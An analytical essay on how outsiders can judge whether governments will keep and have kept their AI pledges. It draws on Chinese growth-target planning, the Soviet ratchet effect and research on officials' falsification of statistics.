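# Judging the credibility of national commitments on AI capability and safety

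## What is a national AI commitment, and what makes one credible?

A national AI commitment is a government's public promise about artificial intelligence. The government might promise to reach a certain amount of computing power by a given year, pass a law, set up a testing institute, or limit which decisions its armed forces leave to machines. Governments have made many such commitments since Canada and China published national AI strategies in 2017, and some are much easier to check than others.

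In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, set a target in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) that the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) should exceed 70% by 2027. In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it. The Chinese target is also unclear, although its number and year make it look firmer than the agreement, because the sentence that sets it doesn't specify whether the 70% is a share of people, firms, households, devices sold or something else.

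The 70% target is a capability pledge, which is a government's public target for what its country will build, buy or adopt in AI. The incident channel is a safety pledge, which is a government's public promise to test, limit, regulate or report on AI to reduce harm. Some statements are both, such as a promise to build a national computing centre for testing dangerous models.

Follow-through means doing what was pledged, by the date given, in the sense the words had when the government made the pledge. The September announcement set a deadline of November 2026 for the US-China AI dialogue but none for the incident channel. When The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) was published on 11 November, the two sides had still not created the channel, but nobody could call it late because it had no deadline. Holding governments to the original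 sense of the words rules out success by redefinition, which is common.

### Targets, promises to act, promises to refrain

Outsiders can check a numerical target once someone has defined what to count. A promise to act, such as passing a law, founding an institute or opening a hotline, is usually easier to check, because the law or institute either exists or it doesn't. But a government can keep such a promise in name only, with an institute that has no staff or a hotline that nobody answers.

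Promises to refrain are much harder to judge because they have no due date. A government can keep one for ten years and then secretly break it in an afternoon, and an outsider who sees no violation cannot tell whether the government is complying or hiding a breach. The wording also matters more, because it determines what is forbidden. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that President Trump and President Xi had agreed in November 2026 that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent described the promise once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only the launch of a "major military operation". Using a drone that picked its own target in a border skirmish would break the promise under the wider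 description but perhaps not under the narrower one.

That promise came from two heads of state, as promises to refrain often do, because the people who would have to hold back answer to them. But leaders' agreements tend to be short, and the public often learns of them from subordinates. In May 2026 the same two presidents agreed that their governments should talk about AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, described the agreement at a daily press briefing. The two governments gave separate accounts of the September agreement. The White House's account, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Beijing's account, which Xinhua carried the same day in *China, U.S. agree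 to establish AI dialogue* (2026), used "artificial intelligence" throughout.

Numerical targets more often come from cabinets and ministries, which need them for their plans. The State Council addressed its AI document to every provincial government and every ministry, the bodies that would have to meet the 70% target. A single ministry can set targets too, but it can write rules only for its own field and has little control over another ministry's budget. Summit communiqués, the joint statements that governments publish after a meeting, mostly contain promises to act, and these are mild because every government present has to accept the text. In the Bletchley Declaration, signed at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, 28 countries and the European Union promised to cooperate on identifying risks, but it is hard to say which of them would be responsible if they didn't.

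Companies sometimes announce commitments alongside a government. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle joined President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. It is unclear whose pledge this is. The money was to come from the companies and their backers, so the government could take credit for any data centres that were built and deny responsibility for a shortfall. This is a bigger problem in AI than in most fields. Analysts at the London think tank Chatham House argue that, outside China's state-directed laboratories, private companies make the most consequential decisions about AI development, largely unregulated and out of public view. Governments that make promises about frontier AI are therefore often promising how companies will behave.

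### Four ways a pledge fails

Governments sometimes make commitments they never intend to keep. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and within about two years it had founded Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid an enormous germ-weapons programme. More often, a government only half means a pledge, or means it until the people in charge change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure rivals who fear its AI, uses the term "type shift" for the problem that a state's intentions can change when its personnel change or when the same people's aims drift. After a government breaks a promise, outsiders will have trouble telling whether it lied or changed its mind.

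Sometimes a state sincerely makes a commitment but cannot meet it. In 2015 India's government committed to 175 gigawatts of renewable power by 2022, but the country had about 120 by the end of that year. Most of the gap was in rooftop solar, which reached less than 10 of its planned 40 gigawatts, in part because local electricity companies stood to lose their best customers to it and had little reason to help. Although India still built a great deal of renewable power, a pass-or-fail assessment would put its pledge in the same category as Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret bioweapons program.

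In other cases officials change the definition of what they promised. Boris Johnson's government promised England 40 new hospitals by 2030. The health department's communications guidance then allowed the phrase "new hospital" for a new wing or major refurbishment on an existing site. In 2023 the National Audit Office, which checks government spending, found that the programme would fall short of 40 even on the definition the government used in 2020.

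Countries sometimes misreport their results. Greece joined the euro in 2001 after reporting a 1999 budget deficit of 1.8% of its economic output, below the 3% limit. In 2004 statisticians revised the figure to 3.4%.

Redefinition and misreporting look like success from outside. Officials may also turn to them after a pledge has failed in one of the other ways. A minister who cannot build 40 hospitals, for example, has a strong incentive to count other facilities as hospitals. Outsiders therefore have to judge both whether a pledge will be kept and, later, whether it was, and someone who is good at the first judgement can still get the second wrong. AI targets seem especially vulnerable to redefinition. A 70% penetration target could shift from the share of firms that use an agent to the share of phones able to run one, with the figure still at 70%.

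### Credibility and ambition

In *Beyond the targets*, a study of the pledges that governments submitted ahead of the Paris climate conference, Averchenkova and Bassi (2015) define credibility in the usual way, as the likelihood that policymakers will keep the promises they announce. Patell and Guest instead define a credible commitment as one that adversaries *believe* the state will uphold.

A commitment can be widely believed but unlikely to be kept, or the reverse. A confidence trickster is credible in Patell and Guest's sense because people believe him, and a government with a bad reputation may be about to keep a promise that other countries doubt. Their definition suits their problem, which is how to stop a frightened rival from starting a war, because the rival's decision depends on what it believes. An outsider trying to predict what will happen needs to estimate the probability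 that the commitment will be kept, since other people's beliefs are only their own estimates of that probability.

The probability that a country will keep a commitment depends on when the estimate is made and on the commitment's deadline. A promise about 2030 may be likely to hold under the present leadership but unlikely to hold under the next, so the estimate has to include the chance that the leadership changes before then.

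A pledge's ambition, as distinct from its credibility, is how far it goes beyond some baseline, and the choice of baseline is contested. Averchenkova and Bassi found no agreed benchmark for climate pledges. Governments measured theirs against emissions in a past year, emissions per unit of economic output, or "business as usual", meaning what would happen with no extra effort, while analysts compared them with what limiting warming to 2°C would require. Business as usual is probably the best baseline for AI pledges, because AI use is growing quickly in many countries regardless of what their governments announce.

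A pledge to do what would have happened anyway is highly credible but provides almost no information. Such pledges are common in diplomacy. For example, the White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) records that the two countries "decided to maintain communication and cooperation" on Afghanistan, a pledge that would have been hard for either side to break.

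The point can be put in numbers. Write F for follow-through. Credibility is then

Pr(F | pledge),

the probability that the thing happens given that the government has promised it. How much the outsider has learned from the promise is the difference

Pr(F | pledge) − Pr(F | no pledge).

A pledge that will probably fail can change a forecast more than one that will almost certainly be met. Suppose phone makers are already putting AI into nearly every new handset, and an analyst gives a country a 95% chance of reaching 70% adoption even without a government target. When the government announces that target, the analyst's estimate rises to 96%. A second country then pledges to make its own advanced AI chips within three years, and the analyst's estimate that it will succeed rises from 5% to 25%. (All four probabilities are invented.) The chip pledge is far less credible, but it raised the analyst's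 estimate by 20 points, compared with one point for the handset target.

The difference mixes two effects. An announcement can reveal what a government was already planning, and it can also bring the result about, because officials start working towards a published target. Separating these effects hardly matters for forecasting, but it matters a good deal for judging whether the pledge changed anything.

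Averchenkova and Bassi suggest that some countries preferred "playing it safe" in their climate pledges to setting targets they might miss. A government that keeps all its promises may therefore simply be promising little, so any judgment of its track record should consider how hard the targets were. But an agreement made up of timid pledges doesn't achieve much. In an essay on the Paris Agreement for Brookings, a Washington think tank, David Victor and colleagues argue that bold voluntary pledges can work, but only if real intentions and effort lie behind them. They describe credibility as the main currency of diplomacy wherever enforcement is impractical, which in their view is nearly everywhere.

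### What can move an outsider's estimate

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making or abandoning. A government can issue one whether or not it intends to keep its promise, so the statement should hardly change an observer's estimate of whether the government will keep it. Cheap talk can still be informative, because two governments that both fear an accident have a reason to be truthful with each other about accidents.

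A costly signal is a statement or act that imposes a loss on the sender, either immediately or if the sender backs down. It is informative because a sincere government is more willing to accept that loss. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a government is sincere, and that 80% of sincere governments would send the signal, compared with 20% of insincere ones. Seeing the signal should then raise the outsider's estimate to 80%.

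Researchers disagree about where a plain public promise falls between cheap talk and a costly signal. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, writing in 2023 for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, count public commitments among their four kinds of costly signal, reasoning that a leader who backs down in front of an audience suffers for it. Patell and Guest are doubtful, at least about promises of restraint made to rivals. They think it unclear whether American voters would want to punish a president for breaking his word to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain by it. If they are right, the same promise might be a costly signal when made to voters or allies but close to cheap talk when made to an adversary.

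Both ideas help with the forecast, but checking a claim of success takes different evidence. A proxy measure is something an outsider can measure independently that should move with the official figure, as electricity use does with factory output. For AI, the number of advanced chips that foreign suppliers ship to a country is a proxy for its compute, the processing power (mostly from specialised chips) that developers use to train and run AI models. Proxies are incomplete, and a count of chips shipped to China would miss the computing power that Chinese firms can rent in data centres abroad. That option is why the US Commerce Department moved in November 2026 to restrict the chips in those centres too.

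Verification means that another party checks, with its own evidence, whether a government is keeping a commitment. It is stronger than a proxy because the checker examines the thing itself, but this requires the consent of whoever holds it, which is scarce in AI. The Chatham House analysts judge that China cannot accept terms that would open confidential model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes to third parties. They also find that most regulators lack the computing resources to evaluate frontier models themselves, and so rely on what developers report or agree to show them.

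## How are plan targets set, and what does a target tell an outsider?

The State Council issued its 70% AI target through a planning system that China has run since 1953. Researchers have studied that system most closely through its economic growth targets, because provinces and cities publish their own, which are easy to compare with actual growth.

Chinese leaders settle the national growth target in private at a conference in December, and the prime minister announces it in March, when China's legislature, the National People's Congress, opens. The 2026 target was 4.5 to 5% (Hofman 2026, *Deciphering the 15th Five Year Plan*). Around the start of the year, each province negotiates its own target with Beijing, each city with its province, and each county with its city. Each then announces its target at its local congress. *Taming Cycles* (Chang, Wang and Xiong 2025) describes these local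 targets as voluntary. Beijing has a growth rate in mind for each province but keeps it private, and the province can announce a higher one.

Local leaders take the exercise seriously because the level above appoints them and promotes them partly on how fast their area grows. They check progress during the year and step in if growth lags by the summer, often by building roads or airports from a list of projects they keep ready to start. The five-year plans work in a similar way. Each ministry and province writes its own version of the national plan, and Hofman notes that the plan's main indicators help shape individual officials' performance reviews. Heilmann and Melton argue in *规划* ("Planning") that the Communist Party's system for evaluating officials determines how effective the plans are.

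### Binding and expected targets

Since the 11th plan (2006–2010), Chinese planners have divided the targets in a five-year plan into two kinds. Officials are responsible for meeting binding targets. Expected targets are directions the government hopes the country will take, largely through the choices of firms and households. *A Note on China's 12th Five-Year Plan* (2011) gives an example of each from education. Consolidating nine years of compulsory schooling was binding, while a rise in high-school enrolment from 82.5% to 87% was expected.

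Binding targets can make officials do drastic things. The 11th plan included a binding target to cut energy use per unit of economic output by about 20%. In 2010, with the deadline close, Anping county in Hebei province cut off electricity to homes, factories and hospitals in rotation.

An expected target can still matter a great deal. The 13th plan (2016–2020) classed its growth target of 6.5% a year as expected, but China Economic Review's *China's latest five year plan could be its last* reported that the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann called the target the foundation for most of the plan's other efforts. Hofman counts 33 indicators in that plan, almost 60% of them binding, and 21 in the plan for 2026–2030, under 40% of them binding.

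The usual tallies don't show whether officials meet binding targets more often than other targets. *National Targets*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists 14 of 22 targets as fulfilled in 2001–2005, before binding targets existed, then 20 of 23 in the 11th plan and 28 of 28 in the 12th. This increase is not strong evidence for binding targets, because the plans differ in many other ways and the tallies disagree. *why 5 year plans*, from the newsletter chinapolicy, gives 23 of 24 for the 12th plan and 25 of 25 for the 13th, yet the research firm IHS Markit notes that economic growth missed its target in the 13th plan.

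Halfway through the 13th Five-Year Plan, China's planning agency reported that four of the plan's 25 goals were behind schedule (Zhao, 2018, *China Behind on Four Major Components of Five Year Plan*). Two of these, the limits on new construction land and on badly polluted water, were binding. The other two, the shares of the economy going to services and to research, were expected. The plan had 13 binding goals and 12 expected ones, so the two kinds were behind at about the same rate. Four cases prove very little, but binding targets should have done better, because planners tend to make a target binding when the government controls the outcome.

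The government also misses some binding targets. The 14th plan (2021–2025) set a binding target to cut carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output by 18%, but Myllyvirta, in *China’s new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions*, puts the actual cut at 12.4%. The government has since changed which emissions the measure covers.

### Why targets grow on the way down

A province's growth target is usually higher than the national one, and a city's is usually higher than its province's. Li, Liu and colleagues (2019) documented this pattern, called top-down amplification, and proposed an explanation in *Target Setting in Tournaments*. The targets below come from the version of that paper circulated in 2017. The growth rates are those the government first announced, taken from Chang and colleagues.

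| Year | National target (%) | Average provincial target (%) | Average city target (%) | National growth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 7 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 9.5 |
| 2008 | 8 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| 2012 | 7.5 | 11.2 | 13.3 | 7.8 |
| 2015 | 7 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

The city targets are more realistic than they look beside national growth, because local governments also reported faster growth than the national statisticians did. Even by the local figures, cities reached their targets only about half the time and provinces about 65% of the time. Local targets have continued to exceed the national one. In 2023, when the national target was 5%, Hainan aimed for around 9.5% and Jiangxi for around 7%, according to Yang (2025), in *Discussion*.

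Chang and colleagues see two motives for a province to announce a higher target than it thinks it needs. A province that privately expects to need 6% can announce 7%, fall slightly short and still satisfy Beijing. The higher target also pushes the province's cities to aim for at least 7%.

Li and colleagues built a formal model in which the leaders of a province's cities compete for one promotion. The model is a Tullock contest, so each leader's chance of winning equals their own score divided by the sum of all the leaders' scores. A leader's score rises with their city's growth, and the province's target determines how much that growth counts.

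In the simplest version, a leader's score is a constant plus the city's growth minus the province's target. As an invented example, suppose the constant is 5 and two cities grow by 10% and 8%. If the target is 6%, the scores are 9 and 7, and the leader of the faster city has a 56% chance of promotion. If the target is 12%, the scores are 3 and 1, and the chance rises to 75%. The same two points of extra growth improve the chance of promotion more under the higher target, so ambitious leaders work harder for them.

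A province can't raise its target forever, because effort is costly and a leader can give up. Let V be the value of the promotion, k the number of competitors, x a leader's effort and ½cx² its cost, where c measures how hard growth is to produce. Evenly matched leaders each win with probability 1/k, so they stay in the contest only if

V/k ≥ ½cx².

If the target demands more effort than this, some leaders will stop trying and average effort will fall. The best target for the province is therefore at the limit, where the two sides are equal. With fewer competitors, each leader has a better chance of winning and will put up with more pressure, so the target can be higher. China has 31 provincial-level governments, but a province has only 10 or 11 cities on average and a city 8 or 9 counties. The model therefore predicts higher targets at each lower level of government, where fewer leaders compete.

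The size of the effect is less convincing than its direction. At the best target, a 1% rise in growth (from 10% to 10.1%, say) must raise a leader's score by 2k/(k − 1) percent, where k is the number of competitors. That is 2.07% for a contest among 31 provinces and 2.22% for one among 10 cities. With the simple score above and growth of 10%, this difference would put provincial targets only about a third of a percentage point above the national one, but in most years the actual gap was two or three points. A different scoring rule could produce a bigger gap, and so could a promotion system that weighs growth more heavily for city leaders than for provincial ones, but then the number of competitors would no longer be the main explanation for the gap.

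Li and colleagues tested the model's prediction that provinces with more cities have lower targets. When they counted every city, each extra one went with a five-year target just 0.03 percentage points lower, which could easily be chance. The result was stronger when they counted only the big cities that together produce 70% of a province's output, reasoning that leaders of small cities have little hope of promotion. Each additional big city went with a target 0.13 percentage points lower. The average province has about six such cities, and doubling that number would lower its target from 9.24% to 8.48%.

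They also examined 517 promotion contests among city leaders between 2003 and 2014. Growth counted for more toward promotion where the province's target was higher, as the model implies. But growth itself had a clear effect only after they allowed for things like a leader's age and time in office.

High targets may have other explanations. A province might announce one to win money from Beijing, but Li and colleagues found no link between a province's target and the transfers it received. City leaders might want to show loyalty, but those who set themselves higher targets were no more likely to be promoted. The economist David Yang, in a comment published with Chang and colleagues' paper, nevertheless considers the motives largely unknown and suggests others, such as attracting investors from regions with lower targets.

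Events after 2012 suggest that the national leadership's priorities affect provincial targets. Xi Jinping took power late that year, and in 2014 he told officials that growth would count for less in judging them. In 2012, every province set a growth target above the national one, by 3.6 points on average. In 2016 only 84% did, and the average excess was about one point. The economy was slowing over the same years, so Xi's message can't explain all of the change.

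### How officials close the gap

Chang and colleagues found that for each percentage point by which growth fell short of the target, a province's infrastructure investment rose by about 0.4% of its GDP. At city level, land sales rose by about 0.07% of GDP and local government debt by 0.76%. Cities can sell land because urban land belongs to the state, and they borrow largely through financing vehicles, companies that local governments set up to raise money outside their official budgets. They rely on land and debt because the regular budget is fixed at the start of the year, before anyone knows that growth will fall short.

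Among provinces with the same actual growth, those with a target one point higher invested 0.4% of GDP more. The higher target may have put pressure on officials to spend, or leaders who already planned to build a great deal may have announced a high target to match. Lowering targets would reduce spending only if the targets were causing it. Under either explanation, a high target goes with more construction, so someone who only wants to know where the money will go doesn't need to settle which is right.

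The researchers also estimated how much local government debt over-optimistic targets added. From 2011 to 2019 the average city growth target exceeded national growth every year, by more than four percentage points at first and about one point later, for a total of 18.4 points. Multiplying that total by the earlier figure of 0.76 gives additional debt worth 14.0% of GDP.

The 14.0% is a rough estimate. The 0.76 comes from debt data for 2015–2022, while the shortfalls cover 2011–2019. Chang and colleagues also estimated the 0.76 from each city's own reported growth but measured the shortfalls against national growth, which is lower, and this probably makes the total too high. On the other hand, as they point out, they left out any city that met its target by borrowing heavily. Local debt grew from about 42% of GDP in 2015 to nearly 69% in 2022, and growth targets probably explain a good part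 of the rise.

The spending also made GDP growth a poorer guide to how the economy was doing. Between 2002 and 2008, an extra point of GDP growth in a province was associated with 1.8 points more revenue growth at the listed companies based there and 0.9 points more growth in retail sales. Between 2011 and 2019, both relationships were indistinguishable from zero. The link between a city's growth and its total factor productivity, which is how much it produces from a given amount of labour and capital, also weakened sharply.

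Some local governments had also been inflating their figures, but Chang and colleagues doubt that false reporting alone could have kept growth so smooth for so long. They think a lot of the growth was real but not very useful. A new road adds to GDP while workers are building it, whether or not anyone drives on it afterwards, and Chinese accounting rules let a city count part of an unfinished project in the year it begins. China already had many good roads and railways by the 2010s, so another one brought less benefit than it would have earlier. Borrowing by local governments may also have left private firms with less credit. When Chang and colleagues presented the paper, the economist Wendy Edelberg raised the possibility that the benefits of these projects are just slow to arrive.

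### The ratchet effect

Target-setting can also lead people to do less than they could. If a planner bases next year's target on this year's result, a good result makes next year harder, and anyone who must meet the target has a reason to hold back. This is the ratchet effect. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed it in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980), using a rule that, leaving aside any automatic yearly increase, is

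next target = old target + λ × (result − old target),

where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly planners react to the last result. Take a factory with a target of 100 and a λ of 0.5. If it produces 120, its next target is 110. If it produces 101, its next target is 100.5.

Soviet factory managers typically earned a large bonus for reaching the target and little more for going beyond it. Suppose a manager can produce 120 and does so two years in a row. The target rises to 110 and then to 115. If supplies run short in the third year and the factory can produce only 112, the manager loses the bonus. A manager who had produced 101 each year would still have a target below 101 and would earn the bonus even in the bad year.

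Holding back can pay even if the bonus grows with every unit above the target. An extra unit earns its bonus once but raises all the later targets. If b is the bonus per unit and r is the yearly rate at which the manager discounts future income, Weitzman's analysis implies that the extra unit is really worth

b × r/(r + λ).

With r at 10% and λ at 0.5, this is a sixth of b, so the manager will make the extra unit only if it takes very little effort.

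Managers therefore had good reason to hide what their factories could do. Joseph Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), which drew on interviews with former Soviet managers, found that they understated their capacity when negotiating the plan and asked for more labour and materials than they needed, to keep a reserve. Planners expected this and demanded more than managers said they could produce, which put honest managers at a disadvantage.

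Soviet reformers later tried to get managers to report honestly by paying them for accurate pledges, in a scheme that Weitzman analysed in 1976. Suppose the planners suggest a target of 100 and let the manager pledge more. The manager earns 0.5 for each unit added to the pledge and 0.3 for each unit produced beyond it, and loses 0.7 for each unit by which production falls short. A manager who expects to produce 120 earns 10 by pledging 120, but only 8 by pledging either 110 or 130, so the accurate pledge earns the most. This no longer holds if the planners use this year's pledge to set next year's starting point, because a high pledge then raises every later target.

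Chang and colleagues use "ratchet effect" differently, to mean that Chinese local governments raise growth targets readily after a good year and lower them reluctantly after a bad one. Weitzman's rule works equally in both directions (a result of 80 would lower the factory's target to 90). Their main test shows that regions were much more likely to raise a target after beating the previous one. It gives little evidence of how far regions lowered targets after missing them, because it records only whether a target went up. Better evidence of reluctance is that average city targets stayed above national growth throughout 2011–2019, although growth had been slowing for years.

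It is less clear how often people hold back. Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that the effect may be absent in some settings. Chinese local leaders have less reason than Soviet managers to hide what they can do, because they compete with their neighbours for promotion and may lose if they hold growth back.

### What to infer from a target

Soviet factory targets were often too low to serve as forecasts because managers had bargained them down, while Chinese cities' growth targets are often too high because city leaders use them to impress superiors and put pressure on subordinates. Before 2008, China's growth usually beat the national target by more than two percentage points, but from 2012 to 2019 it stayed within half a point of the target. By then the national target was an excellent forecast, partly because officials were borrowing and building to meet it.

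A target is better evidence of how much a government cares about a goal, and how hard it is pressing the officials responsible, than of what will happen. Fast growth was the overriding priority in 2012, and the amplification was large. It shrank after Xi played growth down. Before treating any target as a prediction, an outsider should ask who chose the number and what happens to them if they miss it.

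Local growth targets are worth an outsider's attention, even though they are voluntary, governments often miss them, and many economists attribute most of China's growth to markets. In Li and colleagues' data, a provincial target one point higher went with about half a point more growth in the same year, after allowing for the province's usual growth and for national conditions. Electricity use, which local officials find harder to fake, rose by about a full point. The land sales and the debt would also be hard to explain if the targets had no effect. An outsider who expects half of any increase in a province's growth target to materialise will do better than one who expects all or none of it.

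These lessons may not carry over to countries where no official's promotion depends on the target. At least sixty other countries have growth targets, according to Yang's comment. Kenya, for example, aims for average growth of 10% a year until 2030. Yang says it is unclear how many of them tie the target to officials' careers or pass it down through lower levels of government.

Chinese provinces have been setting their own versions of the national AI target. If AI targets work like growth targets, a province that announces a higher figure than Beijing's will probably spend more on data centres and subsidies, but its figure will be a poor guide to how many people use AI.

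## Why do officials overreport, and how have outsiders found out?

Officials who are about to miss a target can try harder, as Chinese city leaders did when they borrowed to build roads, or they can overreport, which means claiming more than they have achieved. They do this by giving false figures, relabelling activity so that it counts towards the target, or changing the target's definition.

### False figures

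Some of the best records of officials inventing results come from the Soviet Union. A factory director whose output fell 1% short of the monthly plan lost a bonus worth 20 to 50% of basic salary, and so had a lot to gain by inventing the missing 1%. Russians called these invented additions *pripiski*. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) studies 59 cases that went to trial in 1946 and 1947, and 88 cases from 1943 to 1962 that Communist Party investigators considered proven.

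The frauds were large, averaging 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party cases. But the claimed results were modest, because a bigger claim would have raised the next target. In the 16 party cases where the claimed result is known, the lowest was 100% of the plan and the median was 100.9%.

A false report was hard to keep up alone, because the customer would notice that the goods hadn't arrived. The average fraud investigated by the party therefore involved five people, and one involved 76. Superiors often helped, since their own record depended on the factories and farms below them. In August 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported that it had met its monthly plan, which it didn't complete until 15 September. By the end of September it was 44% short of that month's plan. The provincial party secretary told the director to catch up quietly, and on 2 October the factory reported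 completing 100.3% of the plan.

Farms also used fictitious sales to meet their delivery plans. In November 1960 officials in Ovruch, in Ukraine, gave farms receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes that the farms would supposedly store until spring, and paid them 680,000 rubles. In spring there were no potatoes, so the farms bought back the missing crop at the retail price, for 1.4 million rubles. On paper, the farms had met their delivery plan and the state had made a profit on the potatoes, but the farms had lost 720,000 rubles and the cities had received none of the potatoes.

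People who suffered from the frauds, or resented them, often exposed them. The Chelyabinsk tank workers grumbled when their factory won a national prize they knew it didn't deserve. Residents of the same city protested after its leaders accepted as finished 36 apartment blocks that lacked floors, heating and in some cases roofs. In 1958 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev began a campaign to match American meat consumption by 1965. Ryazan province led the way with astonishing figures, partly by counting the same meat more than once as it travelled between provinces. One province could meet its plan by buying its neighbours' meat, but they couldn't all do this at once. The scheme collapsed in a public scandal in January 1961, and Ryazan's party leader shot himself.

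Managers took these risks partly because the usual punishment was light. Four out of five party cases ended with the offender moving to another job or receiving something milder, such as a reprimand. Harrison suggests that false reports could suit everyone when a plan was impossible, because the leadership never had to admit its mistake. The Soviet Union was an extreme case of a common problem. In a 2009 survey by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, 6.6% of companies that paid senior executives a fixed salary had experienced accounting fraud, and 15.5% of those where performance determined more than half of executives' pay.

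Harrison's files are better evidence of how managers cheated than of how often. They contain only the cases that investigators caught and chose to record, probably the more serious ones, so the typical fraud was surely much smaller than 22%. Harrison estimates that perhaps one minor fraud in a thousand reached the files, but the estimate relies on a comparison with surveys in which 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating data and 34% to lesser misconduct, and Soviet managers may have behaved quite differently.

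Changes in the amount of cheating affect growth figures more than how often officials cheat. The economist Alec Nove argued in 1956 that if managers exaggerate by the same proportion every year, reported output will be too high but its growth rate will be right. Harrison's cases came in waves that peaked during the war, in 1952, and in 1960. If the total amount of cheating followed the same pattern, reported growth was too high while a wave was building and too low while it receded.

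Outsiders can look for signs of manipulation in China's local growth figures without a confession. If officials don't manipulate their results, narrowly missing the target should be about as common as narrowly beating it. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *GDP Management to Meet or Beat Growth Targets*, compared each region's reported growth with its target for 2002–2015. Prefectures (the level of government below provinces, mostly cities) met or narrowly beat their targets 171 times and narrowly missed them 36 times. For provinces, the counts were 39 and 11.

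The researchers borrowed this test from studies of company accounts, where suspiciously many firms report tiny profits and suspiciously few report tiny losses. Some accountants think that pattern comes from how researchers scale profits, or from samples that leave out small loss-makers. *GDP Management to Meet or Beat Growth Targets* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the study, argues in response that growth rates need no scaling and that the sample includes every province.

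The pattern also seems to have weakened in 2013–2015, when Xi Jinping played down growth. The 2014 version, whose data ended in 2012, counted 118 prefecture results at or just above the target and 12 just below, a ratio of about ten to one. If the earlier counts stayed the same in the final version, 2013–2015 added 53 results at or just above the target and 24 just below, or about two to one.

A more serious objection is that officials can produce the same jump honestly. Lyu and colleagues point out that real effort spread evenly over all cities would raise every result and leave no jump at the target. But a mayor who expects to miss by a tenth of a point has much more reason to hurry a project along than one who expects to miss by three points. To separate the two explanations, the researchers estimated real growth from electricity use, freight and bank loans, and called the rest of the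 reported growth "paper" growth. They found a strong jump at the target in paper growth and a weaker one in real growth. This suggests that officials both inflated their figures and made real efforts, but paper growth also includes any real growth that the three indicators miss, such as growth in services.

Chen (2025), in *Growth at the Margin*, argues that most of the effect is real, at least in manufacturing. Results just above the target were 1.5 to 2 times as common as they would have been without the incentive, a smaller excess than the five-to-one ratio suggests. In more than 300,000 yearly records from manufacturing firms, output, energy use and pollution all jumped in cities that had only just met their targets. Since firms have less reason to fake pollution than sales, Chen concludes that over 80% of the jump in output reflected real production. However, some of the extra goods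 were piling up in warehouses.

Chen also found that officials who met their targets were promoted about a year and a half earlier than those who missed them. *Career Incentives and GDP Falsification* (Ni and Jiang, 2024) covers several other studies that compare periods when this reward matters more or less. The political scientist Jeremy Wallace found that provincial GDP growth exceeded electricity growth by more when a province's leadership was changing. Zhou and Zeng compared mayors who were still eligible for promotion with mayors who were too old. The eligible mayors reported GDP 2 to 3% higher, but night-time light measured by satellite grew only 0.5% more in their cities.

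Ni and Jiang expected young officials to falsify growth figures more, because they would enjoy a promotion for longer. In data from 287 cities, young leaders had faster real growth and falsified less. Ni and Jiang think young leaders are better at producing growth and so have less need to falsify the figures.

Some of the false figures were very large. According to Chen, the governor of Liaoning province admitted in 2017 that the province had inflated its revenue and GDP figures by over 20% between 2011 and 2014. Binhai, a development zone in Tianjin, cut its reported GDP for 2016 from over 1 trillion yuan to 665 billion. National auditors found that the town of Henglan in Guangdong had reported 8.51 billion yuan of industrial output in 2012 but produced only 2.22 billion. That same year, the National Bureau of Statistics began collecting data directly from larger firms so that local governments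 couldn't alter it. A test for jumps at the target would probably miss exaggerations this large, because officials who inflate GDP by a fifth don't need to stop exactly at the target.

Beijing is still trying to stop the practice. *Just how far are China's local officials going in falsifying performance data?* (Wei, 2026) describes local cases that came to light during a campaign to give officials a "correct view of political performance". In its September 2026 plan for statistical reform up to 2030, the statistics bureau promised to punish false reporting, concealment and refusal to report.

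### Relabelled activity

Officials can overreport by relabeling money that was spent on something else. This is much harder to catch than reporting output that doesn't exist, because the money is real and the receipts are in order.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a programme that cuts the tax rate of high-tech firms to 15%. The normal rate was 33% before 2008 and has been 25% since. To qualify, a firm must spend a minimum share of its sales on research and development (R&D). That share was 5% for all firms before 2008, then became 6% for small firms, 4% for medium ones and 3% for large ones. A firm just above its threshold therefore pays much less tax than a firm just below it.

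The researchers had confidential tax records from 2008 to 2011 for about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year. Small firms clustered at 6%, medium firms at 4% and large firms at 3%, and no group clustered at another group's line. Large foreign-owned firms already had low tax rates before 2008 and showed no clustering then, but they started clustering at 3% once the reform removed those rates. The tax cut was clearly influencing what firms reported.

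Clustering alone doesn't show whether firms did more research or only reported more. Chinese accounting rules made it possible to check, because they put R&D under administrative expenses, alongside office salaries and business travel. If firms were moving office costs into R&D, their other administrative expenses should fall just where R&D reaches the threshold. They did, by 0.8% of sales for large firms and 1.3 to 1.4% for medium and small ones.

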